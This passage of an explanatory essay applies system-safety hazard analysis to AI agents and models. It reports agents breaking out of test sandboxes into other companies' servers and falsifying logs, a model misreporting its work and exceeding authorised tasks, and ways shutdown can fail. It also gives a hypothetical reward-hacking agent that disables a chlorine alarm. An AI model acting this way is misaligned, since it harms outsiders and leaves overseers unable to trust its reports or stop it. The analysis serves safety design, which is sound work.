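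|---|---|---|
| Drafts advice | Nothing yet, since the clerk enters, approves and sends the payment | The product shows the clerk an account number that is not the supplier's |
| Proposes a payment | Entering the payment | A payment order for an account that is not the supplier's is waiting for approval |
| Pays unless stopped | Sending the payment | A payment order for an account that is not the supplier's will leave within two hours, and nobody who could cancel it has checked it |
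| Pays alone | The last chance to stop the payment | The product can send money to an account that nobody at the bakery has verified |

Once the product handles payment orders, the analyst can describe the state of an action. The bank's records show whether an order is waiting, scheduled, sent or settled. When the product only gives advice, the analyst can describe just what is on the screen, and what happens next depends on the clerk.

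In the advice design, as with the dosing assistant, even a correct note is a hazard if the worst case includes a clerk who mistypes account numbers. That problem disappears when the product fills in the form, because nobody retypes the numbers.

But each step also brings the hazard closer to the loss. When a model makes payments on its own, the obvious hazard is that it has sent money to the wrong account, and by then the money may be gone. The table therefore treats an earlier state as the hazard, a permission that somebody can find and remove before a wrong invoice arrives.

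In earlier sections the analyst redrew the boundary around an unchanged system. Here the boundary stays around the product while work moves across it, so the proof that redrawing creates no new danger doesn't apply. If the analyst instead drew the boundary around the whole accounts office, including the clerk, all four designs could share one hazard, that a payment is about to go to an account that is not the supplier's. The designs would differ only in the control structure inside the office.

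### Five levels of software control

The Department of Defense grades software by how much it controls, because engineers can seldom estimate how likely a software function is to fail, and past failures of other programs are a poor guide. The table summarizes the department's five categories and gives the closest invoice design for each.

| Level | Name | What the software does | Invoice design |
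|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware that may affect safety, "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention" by a control entity | Pays alone |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a problem and intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Pays unless stopped |
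| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition | Proposes a payment |
| 4 | Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, "but does not require operator action to avoid a mishap" | Drafts advice |
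| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor provides information that matters to safety | None |

The match is an analogy, since a bank transfer isn't hardware, and it holds only under certain conditions. A clerk who approves payments completes the command, as level 3 requires, but level 3 also requires several independent mechanisms, so the bakery would need another check, such as a program that compares the account number with the supplier's record. The design that pays unless stopped belongs at level 2 only while somebody is watching. A payment that the model schedules at 7 p.m. leaves at 9 p.m., so if the clerk starts work at 8 the next morning, the software is autonomous overnight.

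Advice can also be more dangerous than "influential" suggests, as when an assistant shows a nurse a fatal dose. Level 4 probably covers this case, because the Department's next table gives influential software a row for catastrophic mishaps. Read literally, though, the definition of level 4 excludes it, because it uses "safety-related", the Department's term for mishaps of its two lower severities, which exclude death.

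That table combines the level of control with the severity of the worst mishap to give a criticality index from 1 to 5. The dollar ranges are the Department's thresholds for financial loss, and death, injury and environmental damage have their own.

| Level of control | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to under $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to under $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
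|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work:

- Index 1: analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing.
- Index 2: do the same, without analyzing the code.
- Index 3: analyze the requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety testing.
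- Index 4: do safety testing only.
- Index 5: do nothing further, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

For a single $4,800 invoice, every design has index 4, whether or not a clerk approves the payment. But the worst case depends on how much the product could send. If the bakery's account holds $3 million, the severity is critical, and the index goes from 4 for a model that only advises to 3, 2 and finally 1 for a model that pays on its own.

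The bakery could ask its bank to cap the product's payments at $50,000 a day, which would make the severity of one bad day negligible. But if the clerk reads only the monthly statement, 21 bad working days could cost $1.05 million, and the severity would be critical again. How much a cap helps therefore depends on how soon somebody notices a problem.

Index 1 is hard to satisfy with a language model because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can review the way they would review code. If a program doesn't do the index 1 work, the Department records the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

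The Department grades software functions, not whole programs, so an easier option is for the bakery to put a short conventional program between the model and the bank. This program would refuse any payment to an unverified account or above a set amount, and engineers could check every line of it. The model would then have no authority to pay anyone the bakery hadn't verified.

### What the designers gain and lose

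Designers can control an agent's actions in ways they can't control what people do with a model's advice. The county health department couldn't tell whether a parent followed its assistant's advice, but the bakery can log every payment order with its amount, account and time. It can also limit orders to listed suppliers and allow only one payment per invoice number. It can cancel an order during the two-hour queue, but once the money leaves, it may need the recipient's cooperation to get it back.

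Agents sometimes falsify such logs. During tests at OpenAI in July 2026, agents broke into another company's servers, an incident discussed below. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents in that incident did. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The bakery should therefore rely on the bank's record of payments, not the agent's own account.

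The designers lose the clerk's judgement. She might know that the supplier's owner was complaining about her bank last week, or think it odd for a bakery to order 40 tonnes of rye. The conventional program can check only conditions that somebody thought of. The more problems the clerk used to catch without being asked, the more the designers have to discover and write down before they remove her.

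A model that acts quickly can repeat an error many times before anyone can react. Suppose it starts paying the wrong accounts, one $4,800 invoice every 20 seconds. In 30 minutes it sends 90 payments worth $432,000, and in two hours it sends 360 worth about $1.7 million. On the Department's scale, the first loss is marginal and the second is critical.

Both delays have counterparts at AI companies. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that staff who receive its most severe alerts must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a lawsuit reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an agent got out of its isolated environment during training on 20 September 2026, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two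 hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim.

With a two-hour hold on payments, the clerk could cancel the whole queue before anything left if the response took 30 minutes. If it took two hours, the first payments would already be leaving. The hold has to be longer than people actually take to respond, which the bakery can measure with drills.

Strangers also become part of the environment. A model's advice mostly affects whoever reads it, but an agent can affect anyone whose computer or account it can reach. If the bakery's agent pays the wrong account, the owner may be someone who has never heard of the bakery, and her bank may freeze the account while it investigates. She has no training, no contract and no way to report the problem. The analysis should count her loss too, although nobody asked her what losses she would accept.

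### Approval as a formality

Suppose the bakery chooses the design in which a clerk approves each payment, and the model proposes 300 a day. A clerk who spends an hour on them has 12 seconds for each. Almost all are correct, so approving without reading nearly always gives the right result, and after a few months she may stop reading. The product would still be classified as level 3, but in effect the model would be making payments without review.

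The clerk's screen can cause the same problem. If it shows only the model's summary of the invoice, she can't tell if the model misread it. She needs to see the invoice itself beside the supplier's record.

The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by effectiveness, with removing the hazard through design at the top and procedures and training at the bottom. It warns against relying on procedures alone where a mishap could be critical or catastrophic. An approval button is a device, but whether the clerk reads before pressing it depends on procedure and training, so her approval shouldn't be the only safeguard for the bakery's $3 million account.

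One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If a program can match most orders to a delivery and a known account, the clerk might see only the six a day that go to new accounts, and could spend ten minutes on each. The bakery can test her attention by adding deliberately wrong orders that the bank will not carry out. If she approves 15 out of 20, she catches a quarter of the errors, and the analysis should use that figure.

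Approval can weaken if the bakery exempts one kind of payment after another, just as exceptions can weaken a coding agent's safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues found the conditions for this in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which name somebody who can temporarily expand where a model operates, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. The frameworks also mention authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model without naming who holds it. The companies may have assigned these powers internally. For a design that pays unless stopped, though, the name of the person who can stop it is the most important entry in the control structure.

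### Boundary and barrier

The system boundary is a line in an analysis, whereas a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a company runs an agent, is a technical barrier that can fail. The two are easy to confuse because people often put them in the same place. An analyst might draw the boundary around the sandbox and then ignore the internet because the sandbox blocks it, which leaves out the case where the sandbox fails. The sandbox belongs inside the system as a safeguard, and whatever lies beyond it belongs in the environment.

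A sentence in a prompt, such as "you have no internet access", only gives the agent information, which may be wrong. It is not a boundary or a barrier. The incidents of 2026 include both a failed barrier and a false statement in a prompt.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. Instead, they gained access without permission to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. They obtained limited private data, and IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

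OpenAI could have prevented this at several points. It had tested the sandbox, which failed anyway. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other companies' environments. Hugging Face could have fixed weaknesses in its own software, but it had no part in the tests.

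OpenAI had removed much of its customer protection to find out what the models could do. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about the same models under test from a hazard analysis of ChatGPT.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been counted as part of the environment. The tests relied on the agents being offline, and an agent that really is offline can't harm an outside company. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, so a stated limit on their task was not enough to stop them.

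Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that in six of them its models had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The prompts had said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, so there was no barrier at that point to fail.

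Anthropic writes that either it or Irregular could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by checking the connections before the tests, watching the logs in real time or reviewing past runs more thoroughly. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. Neither company had counted the affected organisations as part of the environment, and the models treated them as part of the exercise. In STPA's terms, the models had a wrong process model, like the brake control unit that registered a landed aircraft as still in the air.

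A correct process model didn't always help. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the systems were real but continued. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. Whether developers can control what an agent aims at is a separate problem.

Anthropic classes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and contrasts them with OpenAI's. The distinction matters for the remedy, but one hazard covers both companies:

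- Hazard: An agent under test can reach a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. [outsiders lose data or service]
- Constraint: An agent under test must not be able to reach any computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

Defining the hazard as "an agent breaks out of its sandbox" would have covered OpenAI's incident but missed Anthropic's, where the agents had nothing to break out of. The wording above also describes a state that exists before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's agents had unintended internet access by 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A company can check for this state by trying to connect to the internet from the test machine before starting an agent, though this would miss a route that only a skilled attacker could find.

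Anthropic's search at first covered only runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had wrongly excluded a set of runs that also had access, so the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as serious.

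California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported 27. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that all large developers share.

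Outside companies can't inspect a developer's tests themselves, so they depend on someone who can. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors to the company's internal tools and systems. METR can publish its findings on incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of things like customer data.

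## Can a hazard list capture harm that builds up over many interactions?

The bakery's daily cap on payments didn't stop small losses from adding up to a large one. Products with hundreds of millions of users can do similar harm, in two forms that people often confuse. In the first, a dangerous reply is very rare, but there are so many conversations that it happens every day. An ordinary hazard list can include this. In the second, every reply is acceptable but together they do harm. This is harder to list because it may be outside any single company's control.

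### One in a million, a billion times a week

The Department of Defense describes each of its probability levels twice, for an individual item and for a fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely but possible during the life of one aircraft, while a fleet operator can reasonably expect it to happen. The threshold between "remote" and "improbable" is one in a million, and the Department says programs should define the size of the fleet.

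Suppose a chatbot describes a suicide method to a suicidal user in one of every million conversations, and 1.2 billion people each have one conversation with it a week. The table shows how these replies rate on the Department's scale if each is treated as a mishap.

| What the analyst counts | Expected cases | Probability level |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.000001 | Border of "remote" and "improbable" |
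| One user over ten years (520 conversations) | 0.0005 | Remote |
| All users in one week | 1,200 | Frequent |

For a mishap that could kill someone, the risk rises from the border between Medium and Serious to High, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The Department lets analysts measure exposure in several ways, including flight hours, miles driven and years of service. All three figures for the chatbot are correct, but whoever decides whether to accept the risk needs the figure for all users.

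An average over all users also doesn't show who is in danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts this into about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method matter. The figure counts people in distress and doesn't show whether ChatGPT replied badly or caused the distress.

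The same share of the 1.2 billion users in the example would be 1.8 million people. Only they can receive the dangerous reply, so 1,200 cases a week is one in 1,500 of them, compared with one in a million of all users.

Testing can't establish that such a reply is rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without a case. To show that there would be less than one case a year among all users, they would need about 190 billion, or three years of conversations from all users. Predictions can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose manufacturer predicted that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

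These numbers don't change the hazard list, because STPA leaves likelihood out of the list, but the number of cases does affect the constraints that apply when prevention fails. At 1,200 cases a week, one happens about every eight minutes, so the company needs people and software that respond all the time, not an occasional investigation.

Good replies can also add up to harm. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people at risk to crisis helplines. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people reported by The Decoder phoned, the helplines would receive 120,000 extra calls a week, and some callers might not get through. Each referral would still be correct, as in the health department's example, where good advice could fill the clinics.

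### Acceptable replies that do harm together

An experiment shows how a tool can benefit individuals but harm the group. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, while others could get one idea or up to five from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another.

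Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed other researchers' experiments in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025) and reached a similar result. In one task, participants had to invent a toy, and nine people who used ChatGPT gave theirs the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", independently of one another.

These results come from short experimental tasks, so they don't show that published fiction or new products have become more uniform. The loss is also unclear. A reader who enjoys one of the stories has lost nothing, and stakeholders would have to decide whether they value variety enough to list less of it as a loss.

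The loss is clearer when uniform decisions shut people out. Suppose 10,000 qualified people all apply to the same ten large employers in a region, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers use different models whose errors are unrelated, almost nobody is rejected by all ten. If they share one model that always judges an applicant the same way, all ten reject the same 1,000 people.

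| Employers that share a model | Qualified people whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 |

Every row has the same 10,000 wrong rejections, and an auditor examining any one employer would find the same 10% error rate. The rows differ only in how the rejections are spread among applicants. When errors are unrelated, most applicants get one or two wrong rejections and find work elsewhere, but when employers share one model, 1,000 people get ten each.

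An analyst who draws the boundary around a single employer's software can't describe this harm properly, because the other nine employers become part of the environment. If the worst case includes rejections by all nine, every wrong rejection is a hazard, and the employer must never make one. If it doesn't, the applicant loses only one opportunity, and the analysis misses the danger. The danger depends on how many employers rely on the same judgement, which is not a property of any single decision.

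### A hazard for a whole job market

One remedy is for the model's provider to include its customers in the system and track how much they collectively rely on its model. Engineers already do something similar for pollution. When a Department of Defense contract calls for an environmental hazard analysis, the contractor records how much of each pollutant the system gives off in normal operation.

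For the screening model, the provider could write:

- Hazard: The provider's model rejects applicants without human review at more than seven of the region's ten largest employers. [qualified people shut out of work]
- Constraint: The provider's model must not reject applicants without human review at more than seven of the region's ten largest employers.
- If the hazard occurs: The provider must detect it within a month, and the employers above the limit must have a person review every rejection until the number falls.

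This fits Leveson and Thomas's criteria. It describes a state of the provider's whole service, that state leads to a loss if the remaining employers happen to reject the same people, and the provider can sell its product without entering it. The limit of seven comes from the table, where it leaves about one person in 10,000 with no offers. The limit would be different with other error rates, or if stakeholders considered that too many.

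The provider knows who its customers are, but employers would have to tell it whether a person reviews the rejections. If reviewers nearly always uphold the model's rejections, the provider should count those employers as having no review.

### Who could control the total

Providers have unusual control over how their models affect a whole population. A carmaker that finds a fault has to recall the cars, while a company that runs its own chatbot can change it for everyone at once, which also means that a mistake in an update reaches everyone at once. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of its policy on emotional reliance by about 80% in recent real conversations. It also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The provider of a screening model would need a similar population-level measurement,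 though OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of those people came to harm.

But no provider controls the total across all providers. Suppose two companies each supply five of the ten employers, and their models reject the same people because the companies trained them on similar data. Neither company exceeds the limit of seven, yet 1,000 qualified people still get no offers.

Let x be the number of employers that use one provider's model, and y the number that use other models with the same mistakes. The hazard is then x + y > 7. The provider can limit x, but can only make an assumption about y. If it assumes that y is at most three, it must keep x at four or below. If y could be eight, the hazard can arise even when the provider has no customers, so no constraint on the provider alone would prevent it. The provider can still list the hazard, but the hazard depends on y, which the provider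 can only monitor.

The Department of Defense has an optional analysis for a "system-of-systems", a set of interdependent systems that together provide some capability. The contractor looks for hazards that would not exist in the separate systems, and traces each one to its interfaces, data and stakeholders. In the job market, analyzing all ten employers and their suppliers together would reveal the shared errors. By the projection argument, the danger isn't strictly new, because each employer's own analysis had left out the other nine.

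The military method assumes that someone commissions the analysis, and its contracts have to name the systems that belong to the whole. Ten competing employers have no joint contract and may not tell one another which software they use. Even if they found the shared errors, each would have a reason to do nothing. Suppose the shared model is the best available, and switching to ten different models with unrelated errors would raise each employer's error rate from 10% to 12%. Wrong rejections would rise from 10,000 to 12,000, but almost nobody would be wrongly rejected ten times. People in the region might well prefer this, but every employer would miss more good applicants.

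Leveson and Thomas use air traffic control to explain how engineers deal with such conflicts. If every airline chose its own times and routes, they might all try to land at Chicago, New York or Heathrow at 5 p.m. Air traffic controllers manage the airspace as a whole, which no airline could do because no airline controls the others. This means some aircraft have to take routes that are not the best for them.

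A labour regulator could have the same role in the job market. It could require employers to report which model they use, test the models on the same sample of applicants to see whether they make the same mistakes, and limit how many employers use models that share mistakes. The hazard would then lie within the regulator's control, and the provider would be one of several organisations it instructs. The regulator would need the legal power to collect this information and staff who can run the tests. It would have no authority over a provider in another country, but it could regulate the local employers.

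### Drift without a dangerous moment

In job screening, an analyst can count a quantity and set a limit on it. Some researchers expect harms that would be harder to list. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI takes decisive action, with one that accumulates. In the second, smaller risks that don't seem to threaten humanity's existence add up until they pass critical thresholds. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes Kasirzadeh's scenario as one in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken society until it collapses.

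In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, people will earn less and have less influence over what firms produce. Governments that get most of their revenue from AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. All of this could happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

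Both works give reasons to doubt hazard lists, though neither is about them. A hazard must be a state that people want to prevent, but each step toward disempowerment may be welcome when it happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which rapid growth hides the loss of influence. A constraint might also just move the problem elsewhere. If the government replaces lost wages with payments from AI profits, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. The regulators who would enforce the constraints could also lose their independence, especially if they can't understand what AI systems are doing without help from other AI systems.

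A safety engineer could answer the first doubt by asking what would be observable before the harm. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money they spend without supervision. They admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a state serves people. Still, an analyst could turn one of their arguments into a hazard: a government collects more revenue from AI companies' profits than from its citizens' work. [loss of political influence]

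Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need of their citizens' support. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but the entry stays on the list because the worst case could be a country with weak courts. The bigger obstacle to listing it is the requirement that people want to prevent it, because many citizens would be glad if companies paid most of the taxes.

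The worry about moving the problem is a reason to analyze the economy and the government together. STPA suits this because it looks for conflicting constraints. The worry about the regulators is harder to answer. An analyst can draw a regulator as a controller and ask how it might fail, but somebody has to correct it when it does. Barrett and colleagues, who cite gradual disempowerment as one form of loss of control, say their framework doesn't yet fully cover systems without a single controller. Leveson counts culture, the courts and self-interest as controls, but adding them to a diagram wouldn't establish who has to act.

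Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely because they include only feedback loops that make the risks worse. In his view, they leave out people who notice what is happening, organize and resist, as people often have with earlier technologies. This is a good objection to a forecast but a weaker one to a hazard list, where a harm only has to be possible. It still helps the analyst identify controls that society already has, such as strikes, elections and protests, and ask what would disable them.

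Kulveit and colleagues argue that police and soldiers limit what a government can do to its citizens because they can refuse orders, and that an automated force would not refuse. They also suggest that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. A hazard list could include the condition that a government can break up a mass protest without the cooperation of any human officer. Inspectors could check for this condition before anyone used the capability, and legislators could prevent it by requiring human officers to authorize and carry out any use of force.

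## Is a model that may be misaligned within its designer's control?

The harms in the job market, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent to maintain the software that controls how much chlorine goes into a town's water. The developer wants the agent to keep the water safe, but trained it partly by rewarding it for closing repair tickets, and the agent learned to aim at closing tickets. When a sensor reports too little chlorine, the agent switches off the alarm and closes the ticket.

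An agent with the right aim could also switch off the alarm by mistake, perhaps because the maintenance log wrongly lists the sensor as broken. If an engineer corrected the log, that agent would switch the alarm back on. The misaligned agent would leave it off, because the ticket would still be closed. The first time it happens, though, the two agents look alike from outside, and nobody can read a model's aims from the billions of numbers that training produces. Developers therefore usually don't know whether the models they are dealing with are misaligned.

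Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary to include whatever the designers have "some control" over. Whether that covers a model that may be misaligned depends on what "control" means.

### Four kinds of control

A developer can shape a model's behaviour through training, limit what the model can do in use, predict what it will do, and withdraw it.

Training changes a model's behaviour a good deal, but designers cannot control the changes precisely. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI had not intended either change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company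 will look for the root cause and then train further models from the same base, rewarding the correct behaviour. So when it shelved the model, OpenAI could measure the result of its training but not yet explain it.

Limits on a model's access work even when its designers don't know its aims. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. A product can't work that way, because users want it to reach their files and tools. As models gain access, OpenAI relies more on their alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. It therefore limits models most tightly when the fewest people use them, and depends more on training having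 worked by the time they can affect the most outsiders.

Prediction is the weakest of the four. Engineers often estimate how likely an accident is from the record of past ones. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to estimate the likelihood of loss of control, because no catastrophic case has ever occurred and tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to provide the numbers. OpenAI's tests did catch the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, which OpenAI did not expect when it set those tests up.

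Developers have the most control over withdrawal. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (reward-based training) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI also temporarily withdrew an internal model that had taken misaligned actions. When it brought the model back, it replayed some of the same situations with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

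A developer can't fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways that stopping an agent could fail even inside the company. For example, the shutdown command might need the agent's cooperation, or programs the agent started might keep running without it. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has done, so the alarm at the waterworks would still be off.

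A company that can retrain a model, disconnect it or stop running it has far more control over it than engineers have over the wind. That control is enough to put the model inside the developer's boundary, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, so the analyst still has to decide what to assume about its behavior.

### Component, controller or environment

An analyst can treat the waterworks agent in three ways. In all three, the loss is that people fall ill from the water.

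| The agent is | Hazard | What a safety argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A component whose behaviour the developer designed | The agent has switched off an alarm that was working properly | Training produces an agent that doesn't do this in conditions like those at the waterworks, and each new version passes the same tests |
| A controller with beliefs and aims that may be wrong | The chlorine level is outside its limits and neither the agent nor an engineer is correcting it | The agent receives accurate readings, puts safe water before closed tickets when the two conflict, and lets engineers overrule it |
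| Part of the environment, with worst-case behaviour | The agent is able to switch off an alarm without an engineer's agreement | The restriction holds whatever the agent tries |

A developer who treats the agent as a component, like a brake, specifies its behaviour, measures how often it departs from the specification, and counts each departure as a failure. This works for faults that turn up often in tests, such as those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It works less well when the agent has the wrong aim, which may not affect its behaviour most of the time. Closing tickets and keeping the water safe usually require the same work, so an agent could handle a thousand ordinary tickets correctly without showing which of the two it was aiming at. To find out, the developer would have to think of cases in which the two aims conflict and test the agent on them.

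If the agent is a controller, then under STPA the fault could be in its process model, which holds its beliefs, or in its control algorithm, the rule by which it chooses commands. A wrong aim belongs in the control algorithm. Many of the accidents described earlier came from wrong beliefs, which the designers could have corrected with better feedback. More accurate readings would not correct the misaligned agent's aim, and might help it find out which alarms generate the most tickets.

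*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett and colleagues, notes that an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process. The waterworks agent controls the chlorine software, and the engineers control the agent. One of the paper's loss scenarios is an AI that has goals its designer didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Barrett and colleagues trace this scenario to the human controller's process model. On that reading, the engineers' false belief about the agent is part of what goes wrong, and the waterworks can address it by not letting engineers assume that the agent will stop when told to.

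Barrett and colleagues include misaligned goals among the causes of losing control, but they say that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, meaning how to give a model the right goals. Carlucci and colleagues set a similar limit on one of their methods. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not apply to an agent deliberately working against its controls.

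If the agent is part of the environment, the analyst assumes that it will do the most harmful thing its permissions allow. The system is then the software and permissions around the model. In the earlier notation, with p for a set of permissions, the hazards are:

H = { p : some action that p allows leads to a loss under some admissible conditions }

Evidence that a model is well aligned would let the analyst rule out some of its actions. Under the worst-case assumption, the analyst deliberately ignores this evidence, so the analysis stays valid if the evidence is wrong.

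The drawback is the same as for the dosing assistant. Any permission useful for maintaining the chlorine software could also be used to damage it, so every useful permission is a hazard. The waterworks can avoid this because its engineers know the safe range for chlorine. They can put a small conventional program in front of the pumps, like the one between the bakery's model and its bank, to refuse any dose outside that range. The hazard is then an agent that can reach the pumps without going through this program. Nobody could write such a program for an agent that designs new drugs, because nobody knows in advance which molecules are safe.

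An analyst can place the same model differently in different situations. The waterworks could make the worst-case assumption about anything that affects the chlorine level and treat the agent as an ordinary component when it writes the weekly report. OpenAI does roughly this over time, coming closer to worst-case assumptions during training than after release.

The placement also affects what counts as an incident. Suppose the agent tries to switch off an alarm and the software blocks it. The attempt is evidence that training failed if the analysis treats the agent as a component, but if it treats the agent as part of the environment, nothing has gone wrong, because the restriction held. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi wants developers to count an intent or attempt as a misalignment incident even if something prevents the action. That seems right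 even for a developer that makes worst-case assumptions, since the next attempt may get past the restrictions.

### The comparison with a human operator

Safety engineers have always had to include human operators, whom they did not design, in their systems. A waterworks has some control of each kind over its operators. It trains them, decides which rooms they can enter, can roughly predict their behavior from experience, and can dismiss them. Nobody can read an operator's aims directly, or a model's.

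Barrett and colleagues use this comparison to argue that STPA may suit AI. They write that humans and AI models are both "grown", both depend on very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and both may behave deceptively. They add that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands of people who are collectively more intelligent than the executive. But they think AI may differ qualitatively from humans in its speed, in how hard it pushes toward its goal, and in how far its deception could scale.

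The comparison supports including the agent in the diagram without first settling what it is like inside. It is also a reminder that dishonest insiders are an old problem. But the two cases differ in ways that change the safety argument.

An employer selects operators who already have a history, such as previous jobs and references. A developer makes its own model, which in principle gives it more control. But the employer knows much more about people in general than anyone knows about models. It can assume, for example, that an operator who lives in the town doesn't want to drink bad water. Each new model also lacks the kind of record an operator brings from previous jobs. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, whose record turned out to be a poor guide to how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave.

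A waterworks operator knows that poisoning a town can lead to prison. The law may also require operators to put public safety before a manager's instructions. A model has no legal duties and faces no legal punishment, so the duty remains with the developer and the waterworks. If an existing safety rule works only because operators fear prosecution, the waterworks needs another safeguard when it replaces the operator with a model.

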